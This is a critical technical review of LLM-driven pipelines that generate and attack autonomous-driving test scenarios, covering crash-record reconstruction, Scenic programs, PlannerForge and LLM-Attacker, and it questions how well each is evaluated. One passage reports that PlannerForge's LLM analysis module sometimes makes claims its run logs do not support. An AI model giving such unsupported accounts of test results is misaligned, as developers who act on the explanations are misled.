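Parashar and Fan report that 17 of the 20 scenarios match their templates in full. But in five clusters, the printed narrative contradicts the template. In one, the automated car turns left in the template but goes straight in the narrative. Only one of the five is among the three mismatches they list. In the other four, a scenario that matches the template can't also match the narrative.

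All 20 narratives end in a collision. In the simulator, the smallest gap fell below the two-metre limit in four scenarios at the first attempt and in a fifth after tuning. Tuning narrowed the gap in 14 of the 16 scenarios that needed it, but the final gap in the other 15 scenarios was still between 3.6 and 18 metres. The system under test may be good at avoiding these crashes, so the large gaps don't necessarily mean the generator failed. The limit may also miss some contacts. Parashar and Fan report side collisions and cite a roundabout scenario as an example, yet its smallest gap in their table is 3.61 metres.

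The four immediate collisions all came from scenes with work zones. Parashar and Fan conclude that the system they tested, the Intelligent Driver Model, reacts less to cones than to vehicles. They also saw it brake early and oscillate while the other car was still far away. The model is a formula from traffic research that sets a car's acceleration from its speed and its distance to the vehicle ahead. Its poor handling of cones is unsurprising because it was designed for following cars, and the result provides little evidence about the software in a commercial robotaxi.

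The experiment has no baseline, so it is unclear whether the crash records helped expose the weakness. Scattering cones at random on 20 MetaDrive roads might have exposed it too.

### Scenic and its extended version

Other researchers put a formal language between the LLM and the simulator. The most common one is Scenic, a probabilistic programming language (Fremont, Kim and colleagues, *Scenic*, 2020). A Scenic program specifies where objects may be and how they behave, using ranges and constraints instead of fixed values. Each sample of the program is one concrete scenario.

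Three earlier systems turned text into driving scenarios. TARGET (2023) used an LLM to translate traffic rules into structured scenarios, then searched a map for a suitable place to set each one. ChatScene (2024) split a description into parts, retrieved a Scenic code snippet for each part and joined the snippets. SoVAR (2024) used fixed templates to extract the details of a crash report, then matched them to a generic map.

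*An LLM-driven Scenario Generation Pipeline Using an Extended Scenic DSL* (Safa, Jiang and Zheng, 2026) builds on TARGET but starts from crash reports in CIREN, another NHTSA database. CIREN holds 2,538 investigated crashes with written summaries and sketches. In one case a woman fell asleep at the wheel on a two-lane road, drifted over the centre line and hit an oncoming Volkswagen Beetle.

GPT-4o mini reads the summary, the sketch and the relevant traffic rules, and fills in a structured file. A grammar prescribes the file's four parts: the environment, the road, the actors and an oracle. The oracle names the section of the California Vehicle Code that somebody violated, a criterion that AutoSimTest's blueprints can lack. Given a second prompt, the model compares its file with the report and corrects it, although if it misread an arrow in the sketch, it may do so again. Conventional code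 then inserts the values into a Scenic template for a straight road, curve, intersection or T-junction. The LLM never writes Scenic itself, so it can't introduce syntax errors.

For the sleeping driver, the core of a simplified program might look like this:

```
speed = Range(8, 12)
ego = new Car on westbound
sleeper = new Car on eastbound,
    with behavior DriftLeft(speed)
require 40 < (distance from ego to sleeper) < 60
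```

The names "westbound", "eastbound" and "DriftLeft" stand for definitions elsewhere in the program. The first line draws a speed between 8 and 12 metres per second for each sample. The next lines put one car in each lane and give the second a behaviour that takes it across the centre line. The last line makes Scenic reject any sample in which the cars start less than 40 or more than 60 metres apart. If they start 50 metres apart and each drives at 10 metres per second, they meet after 2.5 seconds.

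The program also never requires the second car to start in front of the first, a mistake that a compiler wouldn't find. The cars are in opposite lanes, so in some samples they may already have passed each other. In those samples, the sleeping driver drifts across an empty road and the system under test passes the test.

The speed range comes from Safa and colleagues, who use 10 metres per second (36 km/h) when a report gives no speed. The summary of this crash gives none, and 36 km/h seems low for a collision that sent the Beetle's driver to hospital by helicopter. If the other car's direction is missing, the code assumes the car is oncoming because that is the most dangerous case. These defaults keep every scenario executable, but in the finished program they look the same as facts from the report.

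Safa and colleagues compared 50 of the LLM's files with human-written versions. All the environment and road entries agreed, as did 97% to 98% of the entries for actors and violated rules. They note that such a comparison needs a measure of agreement between the human annotators, but they don't give one. For each scenario they generated 2,000 random variants, and two assessors rated 20 samples. In the two best groups of scenarios, more than 80% of the ratings were a full match.

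The variants ran in CARLA, with the open-source driving software Autoware controlling the ego vehicle. A monitor checked 11 California traffic rules. Safa and colleagues report the number of violations for six scenarios. The monitor's results matched those of both human assessors in four scenarios and those of one assessor in the other two.

This suggests that the monitor counts violations much as people do, but it doesn't show that Autoware made a mistake. In the sleeping driver's crash, the script sends a car over the centre line. In another scenario, a car with failed brakes runs into a T-junction, and it is unclear from the paper whether Autoware is driving it. If it is, no software could have stopped the car, and if it isn't, the other driver committed the violation. Safa and colleagues also report that the tests exposed Autoware failures that the assessors had not expected, but they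 don't list these failures or run another generator on the same crashes for comparison.

A collision is more informative about the software when the software could have avoided it. *Generating Safety-Critical Driving Scenarios from Role-Typed Signal Temporal Logic Specifications* (Zeng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a generator with this condition built in. An LLM drafts a specification in which each clause names the vehicle it may move. The program first plans the attack, such as a car cutting in, against an ego vehicle that doesn't react. It then looks for a response that starts only after the attack is observable, and a monitor checks the result against the specification. From written descriptions, the system produced at least one valid scenario for 11 of 16 NHTSA crash types.

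### What the compiler can check

A formal language has clear advantages over free text. A compiler rejects malformed programs, an engineer can read and correct the rest, and one program yields thousands of variants. Getting LLMs to write valid Scenic is also becoming easier. *Chat2Scenic* (Gao, Miao et al., 2026) had an LLM build programs piece by piece using retrieved code and documentation. It produced a program that compiled for 94 of 123 test descriptions (76%), compared with 30% and 16% for two older approaches.

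Whether a compiled program produces the intended situation is a separate matter, and *STADA* offers some evidence on it. Saha, Woodlief and colleagues (2026), in *STADA*, start from traffic rules in temporal logic. Their rule for overtaking a bicycle is

(behind ∧ safe ∧ F in_front) ⇒ X (safe U in_front)

If the car is behind the bicycle at a safe distance and eventually (F) gets in front of it, then from the next time step (X) it must keep a safe distance until (U) it is in front. The part before the arrow is the precondition, and a run that never meets it doesn't test the rule.

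STADA works out the different ways a precondition can come true. For each, it builds a starting scene with Scenic's "require" statements, plans paths for all the vehicles, and adjusts the other vehicles' speeds to keep them near the ego vehicle. Saha and colleagues compared it with random placement and with ScenicNL, an earlier system in which an LLM translates English descriptions into Scenic programs. They gave each method 80 simulations per driving agent and counted how many of 15 feasible situations occurred.

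| Method | With Transfuser++ | With Interfuser |
| --- | --- | --- |
| STADA | 12 | 12 |
| Random placement, ten times the vehicles | 5 | 5 |
| Random placement | 2 | 3 |
| ScenicNL | 2 | 1 |

The comparison puts ScenicNL at a disadvantage, so its low scores are weak evidence about what a current model could do. ScenicNL ran on a June 2023 version of GPT-4 and had one attempt per rule. Only three of its eight programs compiled, and Saha and colleagues counted the 44 missing simulations as empty. ScenicNL's developers had reported that 90% of its programs for California crash reports were syntactically correct, according to *David vs. Goliath* (2025), a comparison of LLMs that write Scenic.

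ScenicNL also repeatedly chose arbitrary intersections for a rule about intersections with stop signs, although most intersections in CARLA have traffic lights. A better model may make this mistake less often, but the compiler will not catch it. STADA finds such cases by checking the trace to see whether the rule's precondition occurred. The same check would flag the scenario in which a sleeping driver drifts across an empty road.

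STADA still requires someone to write the rule in logic, and the scores count situations reached, not defects found. No method made either agent overtake a car by using the opposing lane, because the agents stayed behind the car even when STADA planned a path around it. Crash records raise the same difficulty because they describe what the automated car did, and newer software may not do it again. Parashar and Fan name this as a limitation of their pipeline.

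### From a matching crash to its cause

*TRACE* (Salsabil and Elbaum, 2026) rebuilds reported crashes in CARLA on maps of the real sites. Since the reports don't show where the vehicles were before the crash, an LLM estimates their starting positions. From 100 reports, the pipeline produced 65 usable maps and 52 simulated crashes that matched the reports.

A simulation counts as a match if the vehicles collide within five metres of the reported place, after the reported manoeuvre (left turn, right turn or straight on). The point of impact on each vehicle may differ from the report by up to two hours on a clock face (60 degrees). None of these criteria concerns the cause of the crash. The program also sets up the collision by giving both vehicles the crash site as their destination.

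A car that turns left into the path of a van may have failed to detect the van, misjudged its speed or accepted too small a gap, and the reconstruction can look the same in each case. The detection failure can't recur in MetaDrive, because the driving formula gets the van's position from the simulator and doesn't use a camera. As with the drone that tried to fly through foliage, finding the cause requires rerunning the scenario with only the suspected factor changed.

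*CrashAgent* (2025) uses a model to assign responsibility for a crash and generates a variant in which the ego vehicle avoids the crash by behaving differently. Such a variant can show that the crash was avoidable, but not why the software failed to avoid it. A tester needs to know the cause to keep it constant while varying the scene, as a system called Bug2Scenario tries to do.

A reconstruction that omits the cause of a crash can still be a useful test. Any automated car may meet a driver who has fallen asleep, so the Beetle crash is a reasonable test of evasive action if the program leaves enough time to react. Human crashes may be most useful as examples of what other road users do.

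It is not known whether past crashes predict the failures of new software, and none of these pipelines tests this. Companies presumably fix the problems they find after a crash, and one company's software may easily handle a situation that another's could not. How often a type of crash appears in the records is also a poor guide to its risk. NHTSA's *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting* warns that the counts are not adjusted for the distance that vehicles travelled. Intersections account for 91% of the crashes Parashar and Fan kept, partly because they included vehicles that were turning and dropped those that were changing lanes.

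For a direct test, researchers would generate scenarios from one year's crashes and run them on the next year's software. They would then check whether the simulated failures resembled that software's later crashes more closely than failures from random scenarios did. The older records include a field for the software version, which would help, but companies can have it withheld.

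## PlannerForge: agents for the whole testing process of a motion planner

The crash-record pipelines turn a description into a scenario and leave most of the remaining work to other tools. *PlannerForge* (Gao, Müller and colleagues, 2026) presents a system of LLM agents that also searches a scenario database, edits scenarios, runs them, adjusts the software under test and comments on the results.

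The system under test is a motion planner, the part of the driving software that decides where the car goes over the next few seconds and how fast. The simulator tells the planner where the road and the other vehicles are, so these tests can't reveal faults in perception. Nearly all the experiments use Frenetix, a planner that generates many candidate trajectories and drives the one with the lowest cost. The cost of a trajectory τ is a weighted sum,

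J(τ) = w₁c₁(τ) + … + w₁₃c₁₃(τ)

where each c measures something undesirable, such as hard acceleration or closeness to an obstacle, and each weight w sets how much it counts. A planner with a high weight on obstacle distance will accept a detour to avoid a close pass. If the weight is too high, it may never reach its goal.

### A turning truck in Munich

One of the paper's sample requests is "Munich intersection with light traffic, focus on a turning truck". An LLM converts it into five fields: place, road types, traffic density, vehicle mix and duration. Conventional programs then download the map from OpenStreetMap, use SUMO to fill the roads with traffic, and convert the result into a CommonRoad scenario. The user picks one of the simulated cars as the ego vehicle, or lets the LLM suggest one, and the program gives it a starting state and a goal region. The LLM doesn't generate roads or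 vehicle paths, so it can't invent lanes.

None of the five fields can express "turning". The LLM can add a truck, but the truck's route in SUMO determines whether it turns. "Light traffic" may also have no effect. The benchmark for this step seems to reward the LLM for keeping density and duration at fixed defaults, even though 55 of its 200 requests mention density and 21 give a duration. Another 42 requests specify a motorcycle, bicycle or scooter as the ego vehicle, but the correct answer for these is a car, because Frenetix can only drive cars.

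The user can also search a database of more than 500 scenarios. An LLM extracts the location, descriptive tags, road layout, other vehicles and speed from the conversation. The program keeps only the scenarios that match everything extracted, so one superfluous tag is enough to exclude the right scenario. In the experiments, the LLMs added the tag "traffic_jam" 139 times, although no scenario in the database has it.

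Once a scenario is loaded, a router reads each message and decides whether the user wants to edit the scenario, tune the planner, run a test, analyse results or ask a question. An LLM suits this task because people phrase such requests in many ways. The best LLM classified 99.5% of 200 test messages correctly, compared with 45.5% for hand-written text patterns.

The user might now ask for the truck to turn left, and the router would call the editor. The editor can change a vehicle's route, switch it to one of six driving styles such as "Aggressive" or "Eco", add or remove vehicles, or move the ego vehicle's goal. Frenetix then drives through the scenario while the program records its trajectory, its costs and any collision. If the user wants more cautious driving, an LLM writes new weights into the planner's configuration file. The user can also ask why the success rate is low, and an LLM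 answers from the statistics and logs.

### Why edits go through SUMO

CommonRoad stores a vehicle's movement as a list of positions over time. An LLM can rewrite this list directly, as it does in an earlier tool, From Words to Collisions. Gao, Piccinini and Betz (2025) described that tool's first version in *Risk-Aware Driving Scenario Analysis with Large Language Models*.

Positions that look plausible can still require physically impossible driving. Suppose the positions are 0.1 seconds apart and the LLM places a car at 0, 1 and 3 metres. The car covers the first metre at 10 m/s and the next two at 20 m/s, so it would have to accelerate at about 100 m/s², ten times the acceleration of gravity. PlannerForge avoids this by having the LLM change only the route or the driving style in SUMO's files. SUMO then computes the positions with its own models of how drivers follow other cars and change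 lanes. Because SUMO recomputes the traffic, an edited recording no longer shows exactly what the real drivers did.

Gao and colleagues tested PlannerForge and an older tool, From Words to Collisions, on the same 200 scenarios. Only 31% of the older tool's edits were physically possible, compared with 95% to 100% for PlannerForge's four kinds of edit. All 200 of the older tool's scenarios still ran in the planner, so checking only whether they ran would not have caught the impossible edits. However, the older tool is a modest baseline, because its editing function started as a case study on a single Antwerp scenario, for which its developers tried various prompts.

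PlannerForge's editing benchmark is also easier than the Munich request, because its instructions typically identify the vehicle and the road, as in "Redirect vehicle 14 to edge 595". Making a truck turn left in front of the ego vehicle requires first working out which truck and which road to use.

Even a correct edit may not make the test harder. In 100 scenarios, Gao and colleagues switched the three vehicles closest to the ego vehicle's path to an aggressive style. The number of scenarios with the worst risk score rose from 10 to 20, which they present as a measurable shift towards danger. But of the 84 pairs they could compare, 23 became more dangerous and 18 less so, a difference that could easily be due to chance (p = 0.44).

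### What the prompts contributed

The benchmark covers ten model variants: five commercial models and three open ones, two of which ran both with and without their built-in reasoning. Each received five kinds of prompt. The simplest contained little more than the task. The second added the required format, rules and available options. The other three contained all of that plus worked examples, instructions to reason step by step, or both.

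| Task | Bare prompt | Best prompt |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Generation | 0.783 | 0.957 |
| Database search | 0.180 | 0.880 |
| Routing messages | 0.722 | 0.997 |
| Writing planner weights | 0.675 | 1.000 |

These are the scores of the best model for each task. The database search score is the share of requests for which every returned scenario matched what was asked for. The other scores average several checks, including easy ones such as whether the file has a valid format.

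Much of the improvement came from giving the models information they couldn't have known. With the bare prompt, most models got about 36% of the planner configurations completely right. Gao and colleagues attribute this to requests that needed no change. The figure also matches the 69 of 191 requests that only named weights and their new values, which the models handled correctly almost every time. They failed every request for a preset such as "Safety", which is a specific list of numbers in PlannerForge. Once the prompt included these lists, several models got everything right. The driving-style edits went from about 0% to 100% for the same reason. These results show that LLMs can copy the right values into a file, which is useful but much easier than working out which weights make a planner safer.

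Examples helped GPT-5.4 mini refuse invalid requests. Of nine requests that named nonexistent weights, it refused none with the bare prompt, four when given the list of valid weights, and all nine when given examples of refusals.

Instructions to reason step by step had mixed effects. In the database search, they raised the score of Qwen3.6:35b from 63.5% to 83% with its built-in reasoning switched off, but lowered it from 65% to 40% with the reasoning on. The other two reasoning variants also scored much lower with these instructions. Prompting advice that worked for the models of 2024 can therefore worsen results now that many models reason by default.

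### Emergency braking in CARLA

In *Are requirements really all you need?*, Lebioda, Zolfaghari and colleagues (2025) examined configuration writing more closely, using an older model, GPT-4o. They had it write CARLA configurations for testing automatic emergency braking under UN Regulation No. 152. The table gives Pass@1, the probability that a single attempt is completely correct.

| Part of the configuration | Simple prompt | With an example | With worked reasoning |
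| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Vehicle and sensors | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.80 |
| Starting positions, car ahead | 0.00 | – | 0.65 |
| Starting positions, pedestrian | 0.00 | – | 0.00 |
| Pass/fail checks | 0.45 | 0.90 | 1.00 |

For the starting positions, the example and the reasoning were one and the same piece of Python code, so there are only two results.

The zeros for the vehicle understate how much of each configuration was correct. Even with the simple prompt, an average configuration passed 81% of its individual checks, but one misplaced camera makes the whole file wrong. Camera positions were the hardest part. CARLA measures them from the middle of the car, so a camera one metre behind the front of a 5.5-metre car belongs at 5.5/2 − 1 = 1.75 metres. The prompt that scored 0.80 included this calculation, because Lebioda and colleagues had added worked examples for the two requirements that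 GPT-4o failed most often. The score therefore reflects how the model performs after somebody has found its typical mistakes and explained them. Putting the same 33 requirements in random order reduced the score to 0.10.

The regulation requires the car to approach in a straight line for at least two seconds before the test begins, and the test to begin at least four seconds before a collision. At 20 km/h (5.6 m/s), the car must therefore start at least 33 metres from the obstacle. GPT-4o often left out the first two seconds, which gives 22 metres. The simulator will still run that scenario, and the car may well brake in time, but it isn't the test the regulation prescribes. With a pedestrian, the model also had to time the two paths to meet at the right moment. It wrote valid Python in 70% of its attempts but never got the whole configuration right.

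The pass/fail checks can catch some of these errors. In a 20 km/h test, the car must be travelling at that speed when it brakes, command a deceleration of at least 5 m/s², avoid a crash, and end at a standstill. If the pedestrian arrives too late and the car drives past, the run fails because the car never braked, though a collision check alone would have passed it. The generated speed check looks doubtful because it requires exactly 20 km/h, so a car at 19.98 km/h would fail unless the program rounds.

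Petrovic and Knoll (2026) repeat these figures from 2025, without new measurements, in *AI-Based End-to-End Automotive Design and Software Development for SDVs*, an overview of a larger tool chain. Newer models would probably do the geometry better. PlannerForge leaves most such calculations to SUMO and other programs instead of its LLMs.

### From 200 requests to 165

High scores on single tasks don't guarantee that the steps work together. Gao and colleagues therefore sent 200 requests through the whole chain, with each step receiving the actual output of the one before. They used a commercial model, Qwen3.6-plus, and an open one, Qwen3.6:35b.

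| Requests left after | Commercial model | Open model |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Generation | 192 | 192 |
| Storage in the database | 192 | 192 |
| Database search | 181 | 170 |
| Editing | 165 | 156 |
| Planner run | 165 | 156 |
| Tuning | 165 | 156 |

Unnecessary tags caused most of the losses in the search. In the editing step, edits that set new routes or added or removed vehicles failed most often. The LLM had usually made the requested change, but SUMO couldn't simulate the result or the converter couldn't turn it back into a CommonRoad scenario. For instance, a new route may lead a truck onto a road closed to trucks.

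The last two steps lost nothing. However, Frenetix with its default weights reaches its goal in only about half of its runs elsewhere in the paper, so passing the planner step can hardly mean more than that the run finished. Passing the tuning step is also little evidence that the new weights are good. In a separate test, GPT-5.4 mini wrote 191 planner configurations exactly as requested, but 36 of them made the planner collide.

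A request took about 126 seconds and 42,500 tokens with the commercial model, and 99 seconds and 32,600 tokens with the open one, which ran on a single graphics card. An engineer would need longer, but conventional software is much faster. A keyword search of the database takes less than a hundredth of a second and no tokens, while the LLM search took 22 seconds. The LLM's first suggestion fitted the request in 92% of cases, compared with 67.5% for keywords. The gap is smaller for a user willing to look through five suggestions, at least one of which fitted in 96.5% of cases with the LLM and 86% with keywords.

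### What a higher collision rate proves

For scenario generation, PlannerForge was compared with Scenario Factory 2.0, a rule-based tool that Finkeldei, Thees and colleagues (2025) describe in *Scenario Factory 2.0*. The tool generates a 60-second scenario in about two seconds without an LLM. From 200 requests, PlannerForge produced 193 scenarios that ran in the planner, while Scenario Factory produced 144. PlannerForge's scenarios also included 92% to 96% of the requested cities, road types and vehicles. Scenario Factory was given only the city name, so it could not take the requested road types and vehicles into account.

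Frenetix collided in 20.0% of runs in PlannerForge's scenarios and in 6.1% of runs in Scenario Factory's. Gao and colleagues consider this an advantage of PlannerForge, since testers want scenarios that challenge the planner. However, they acknowledge that the traffic is not reactive. SUMO computes every vehicle's path while it is still driving the future ego vehicle. When Frenetix takes over that car, the others follow the same paths regardless of what it does. If it brakes for the truck where SUMO drove on, the car behind may hit it, just as in a replayed recording.

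A higher collision rate can therefore mean that the scenarios expose more of the planner's mistakes, or that more cars drive into it because they can't react. Some crashes may also have been unavoidable for any planner. To tell these cases apart, one could check which vehicle hit which, rerun the collisions with reactive traffic, and discard scenarios where a collision is unavoidable, as the generator by Zeng and colleagues does. Without such checks, I would not treat the 20.0% as even a rough measure of how many defects the planner has.

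That figure is unremarkable for Frenetix anyway. When Gao, Piccinini and Betz ran the planner on 6,000 scenarios from recorded traffic, it collided in about 1,000 of them, or 17%. So the comparison may mainly show that Scenario Factory's traffic was easy. Finkeldei and colleagues' framework also includes existing techniques for making scenarios harder. One steers the surrounding vehicles until the planner violates a specification. Another changes the vehicles' starting states, and in one example it cut the time to collision from 2.42 to 0.17 seconds. A comparison with those techniques would have been more interesting.

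### Fifteen identical configurations

PlannerForge also used an LLM to tune Frenetix. Starting from the default weights, the LLM wrote a new configuration that raised the success rate over 400 scenarios from 50.4% to 70.2% and reduced the collision rate from 19.0% to 8.4%. About half of the improvement came from fewer collisions, and the rest came from fewer failures of other kinds, such as running out of time.

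The LLM may not have used the failures to correct the weights, even though the tuning looks like a feedback loop. Gao and colleagues repeated the tuning three times for each of five batch sizes, from 50 to 400 scenarios, and all 15 rounds returned the same configuration. If the LLM had drawn on the failures, different failures would probably have led to different weights at least once. The rounds must have used at least some different scenarios, because the default weights succeeded in 46.7% of runs at a batch size of 50. A single batch of 50 can give 46% or 48% but nothing in between, so 46.7% must be an average over different batches.

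The paper's formal description supports this, listing only the current configuration and the user's request as inputs to the tuner. The results of the runs go to the analysis module, which can recommend changes. Most likely, the LLM wrote a generally more careful set of weights that happens to suit Frenetix better than the default.

Gao and colleagues report no results on held-out scenarios. Weights fitted to 400 scenarios may do worse on the next 400, but these weights don't depend on the scenarios, so the omission is less serious than it would normally be. Even if the improvement is real, it is evidence about one set of weights and hardly any evidence that an LLM can learn from failed tests. Giving the tuner the logs in some rounds and withholding them in others would show whether it learns from them.

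The default may also have been easy to beat. Frenetix found a good trajectory in more than 4,700 of the 6,000 recorded scenarios (78%) without LLM tuning. The scenarios and the definition of success may differ, so the two figures aren't strictly comparable. Still, a fairer test would include PlannerForge's own "Safety" preset and an ordinary search over the thirteen weights. It would also need reactive traffic, because weights that work well among cars that never brake may not be the best on a road.

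### The analysis nobody scored

The analysis module is meant to explain why a planner failed. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that it is the only module whose output they didn't score against correct answers, and they report that it sometimes makes claims the run logs don't support. Programs check the other modules' output, but a wrong explanation triggers no error message, and a developer may act on it.

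The module receives batch statistics, a log for each scenario and the planner's weights. It can use these to count collisions and timeouts, as a conventional program could, and to detect that failures became rarer after a weight changed. It doesn't receive the planner's code, so any programming error it reported would be at best a guess.

The earlier paper From Words to Collisions suggests that such a module needs help even with basic facts. Gao, Piccinini and Betz gave three LLMs 100 scenarios that ended in a collision and asked which vehicle the ego vehicle had hit. The models answered correctly in fewer than 25% of cases when given raw coordinates, about 75% when given positions relative to the ego vehicle, and more than 90% with precomputed distances and times to collision. The models were GPT-4o and its contemporaries, and current ones would surely do better. But naming the vehicle is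 only the first part of explaining a collision, and the experiment could not measure false alarms because every scenario contained a collision.

A simple first test of the analysis module would be to set the weight on obstacle distance to zero, let the planner crash, and check whether the module attributes the crash to that weight or to the traffic. A harder test would plant a fault in the planner's code. *DrPlanner* (Lin, Li and colleagues, 2024) addresses this kind of problem by using an LLM to diagnose and repair motion planners, and HINT addresses it by tracing failed driving simulations to faulty code.

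## LLM-Attacker and SERA: choosing scenarios that make a driving system fail

Adversarial generation aims to cause collisions, whereas PlannerForge builds traffic to match a request and any collisions are a by-product. A program takes an ordinary traffic scene and changes the behavior of other road users so that the ego vehicle is likely to crash. For example, a car that kept its lane in the original recording may now cut in. Like search and fuzzing, this method looks for failures directly, but it concentrates on what the other road users do.

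### Crashes no driver could avoid

More aggressive attackers cause more crashes, but these crashes tend to be less plausible and harder to blame on the driving software. Suppose the ego vehicle is driving at 50 km/h beside a line of oncoming traffic when a parked car pulls out eight metres ahead. Even with hard braking, the ego vehicle needs about 15 metres to stop, so it will crash however good its software is. A program rewarded only for collisions will readily find such cases, because they are the most reliable way to cause one.

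Other generated crashes are odd, such as the examples in *Adversarial Safety-Critical Scenario Generation using Naturalistic Human Driving Priors* (2024) of a car hitting another from behind at extremely high speed and of two cars colliding rear to rear. But attackers that drive courteously reveal no failures. *FREA* (2024) therefore steers the attacker towards situations in which the ego vehicle still has a safe way out, and *SaFeR* (2026) combines a similar limit with a model of realistic driving. Leaving a safe way out and driving realistically are separate requirements, because real drivers sometimes cause crashes that nobody else could have prevented.

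In *Learning Responsibility-Attributed Adversarial Scenarios for Testing Autonomous Vehicles*, Xiao, Yan and colleagues (2026) measured how many generated collisions the driving system should have avoided. They kept the attacker's path and replaced the system with a model of the "careful and competent" driver described in UN Regulation No. 157. A collision counts against the system only if this driver avoids it. By that standard, the system was to blame for 7% of the collisions from an older generator called STRIVE, 45% of those from SafeSim and 89% of those from their own generator. The model driver can only brake, so the count misses collisions that a driver could have avoided only by steering.

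*Teach-to-Crash* shows how little a collision rate can reveal. Ghazal, Gaaloul and Maxim (2026) have one LLM write scenarios in which two cars harass the ego vehicle on a highway in CARLA, while a stronger LLM gives advice when progress stalls. They call a collision avoidable if, at some moment in the last two seconds, the ego vehicle had at least five metres of free space to the side or more than

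d = v² / (2 × 6.5) + 1.5

metres of clear road ahead, where v is its speed in metres per second. The formula assumes braking at 6.5 m/s² and ignores reaction time. It gives 57 metres at 60 mph and 37 metres at 48 mph. Lowering the ego vehicle's target speed from 60 to 48 mph left the collision rate at about 91%, but the avoidable share of the collisions rose from 40% to 80%. The thresholds are the researchers' own choices, so the shares are rough, but a tester who saw only the collision rate would have noticed no difference at all.

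### How LLM-Attacker picks its attackers

*LLM-attacker* (Mei, Nie and colleagues, 2025) starts from 485 recorded scenes in the Waymo Open Motion Dataset and runs them in the MetaDrive simulator. In a busy scene, only a few of the many cars are well placed to threaten the ego vehicle, and the method has to find them.

The LLM doesn't judge each scene itself. It writes a function, a piece of code that picks the attackers in any scene from the positions and movements of the cars. A simple function of this kind might give every car a score,

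score = w₁ × closeness + w₂ × closing speed + w₃ × overlap of expected paths

and pick the cars with the highest scores.

Three LLM agents, all running the small model Llama 3.1 8B, develop the function. The first writes an initial version. A program then runs the attacks in the simulator and calculates the success rate, which is the share of scenes in which the ego vehicle crashes. The second agent receives the current and previous versions of the code with their success rates and suggests changes. The third rewrites the code. In each round the agents produce up to 11 candidates, which the program tests on a small set of scenes, and the first to beat the current function replaces it. Once the success rate is high, the agents try small changes to the weights first, because a larger rewrite can ruin a good function. The process took 4.4 hours on average, and simulation took about half of that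 time.

The LLM has no part in steering the attackers. DenseTNT, a model that forecasts traffic, proposes several paths for each attacker and estimates how likely each path is. A conventional program then looks for the path Y with the highest value of, in simplified form,

P(Y | scene) × P(collision | Y, path of the ego vehicle)

The first factor favours normal driving and the second favours crashes. Suppose a gentle lane change has a probability of 0.3 and would cause a collision with a probability of 0.2, while the figures for a wild swerve are 0.02 and 0.9. The products are 0.06 and 0.018, so the program picks the lane change. Multiplying the factors is a neat way to handle the trade-off, but neither measures whether the ego vehicle could still avoid the collision. An attacker also follows its chosen path whatever the ego vehicle does.

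### Attacks on a car that can brake

Mei and colleagues compared the LLM's function with three other ways of choosing attackers: at random, by the shortest time to collision, and by "kinetic field", a formula for how much danger a moving car poses to others. They used two kinds of ego vehicle, one that replayed its recorded path and couldn't react, and one that used a driving policy trained by reinforcement learning (trial and error with rewards). The table shows how often the attacks succeeded.

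| Choice of attackers | One attacker, replayed ego | One attacker, trained policy | Two attackers, trained policy | Five attackers, trained policy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Random | 18.1% | 22.1% | 26.9% | 36.9% |
| Shortest time to collision | 54.2% | 37.9% | 45.4% | 54.0% |
| Kinetic field | 57.7% | 37.5% | 44.6% | 54.8% |
| LLM's function | 63.5% | 45.0% | 50.8% | 54.8% |

Only the results for the trained policy measure driving software, because a replayed car would crash however good its software was. Against that policy, the LLM's function was clearly better than random choice. But with one attacker, simply choosing the car with the shortest time to collision achieved more than two thirds of that improvement, and with five attackers the LLM's function no longer outperformed the kinetic field.

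In one scene, the ego vehicle is turning left across oncoming traffic. The LLM's function picks the oncoming car, which causes a crash. The time-to-collision rule picks a car coming from the right and the kinetic field picks one in the next lane, and neither car causes a crash.

The comparison still gives the LLM an advantage. Its function went through hours of revision to raise the success rate while the rules stayed fixed, and Mei and colleagues don't mention setting scenes aside for the comparison. An ordinary search over the weights of a hand-written score, with the same number of simulations, would have been a better baseline. The revisions also seem to have targeted the wrong ego vehicle. They ended with success rates of at least 83%, and no method came near that against the trained policy, so the agents were probably learning to hit cars that couldn't react.

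It is also unclear how much the LLM learned from the success rates. If a program keeps the better of many rewrites, the function will tend to improve even when the suggestions are poor. *Teach-to-Crash* gives some reason for doubt, because the stronger LLM's advice did not appear to make collisions more likely. At the higher speed, 78% of the scenarios were written with that advice, and their collision rate was 91%, compared with 93% for the rest. This isn't a clean test, because the LLM gave advice only when the search had stalled.

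### Training against the attackers

The generated scenes are also used to train the driving policy. After each training run, the program adds the ego vehicle's latest path to its records and uses these to recompute the attacks, so the attacks change once the policy has learned to avoid the old ones. The LLM is no longer part of this feedback loop, because its function picks the attackers for every scene before training begins and the choice then stays fixed.

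Mei and colleagues trained the policy on 385 of the scenes and tested it on the other 100. The table shows the policy's crash rates, averaged over three repetitions.

| Training scenes | Recorded traffic | One attacker | Two attackers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Recordings only | 22.6% | 40.3% | 45.1% |
| With two attackers (kinetic field) | 19.5% | 31.1% | 37.4% |
| With one attacker (LLM's function) | 13.3% | 22.8% | 29.9% |
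| With two attackers (LLM's function) | 8.8% | 18.0% | 23.8% |

The LLM's function also chose the attackers in the test, which favors policies trained against its choices. The results in recorded traffic are therefore the most convincing. There, the crash rate fell by more than half, and the policy completed about as much of its route as before (75%), so it didn't avoid crashes by standing still.

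The kinetic field's much worse result here is surprising, because its attacks had succeeded almost as often as the LLM's. With only three repetitions, some of the gap may be luck. Training a policy against randomly chosen attackers would have shown how much of the benefit comes from added danger of any kind. Unavoidable attacks may also waste training, since they penalize the policy whatever it does. *From Attacks to Curricula* (2026) keeps only attacks that the ego vehicle can feasibly avoid.

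LLM-Attacker uses feedback but does almost no failure analysis. Its agents receive a success rate and never see the trace of a crash, so they analyse only the code for choosing attackers. *KG-ASG* (Wang, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) makes crashes easier to interpret. It specifies the type of collision and a single main attacker in advance, and other cars may block the ego vehicle's escape but not touch it. An engineer then knows which car was meant to cause the crash and how, but not why the ego vehicle failed to respond.

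### PCASim: prompts and attackers that react

*PCASim* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a newer system, starts from a user's description, such as a car going straight while another turns left across its path. It uses RAG to find similar scenes recorded at urban intersections, and an LLM writes a structured description of the new scene. The system then converts this description into Python code for highway-env, a simple driving simulator. Next, it uses reinforcement learning to train the attacker to disrupt the ego vehicle. The attacker chooses each move based on what is happening around it. Once the attacker is good enough, the system freezes it, trains the ego vehicle to avoid it, and adds successful escapes to the collection of scenes.

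| Ego vehicle's task | Crash rate before training | Crash rate after training |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Braking | 72.7% | 46.1% |
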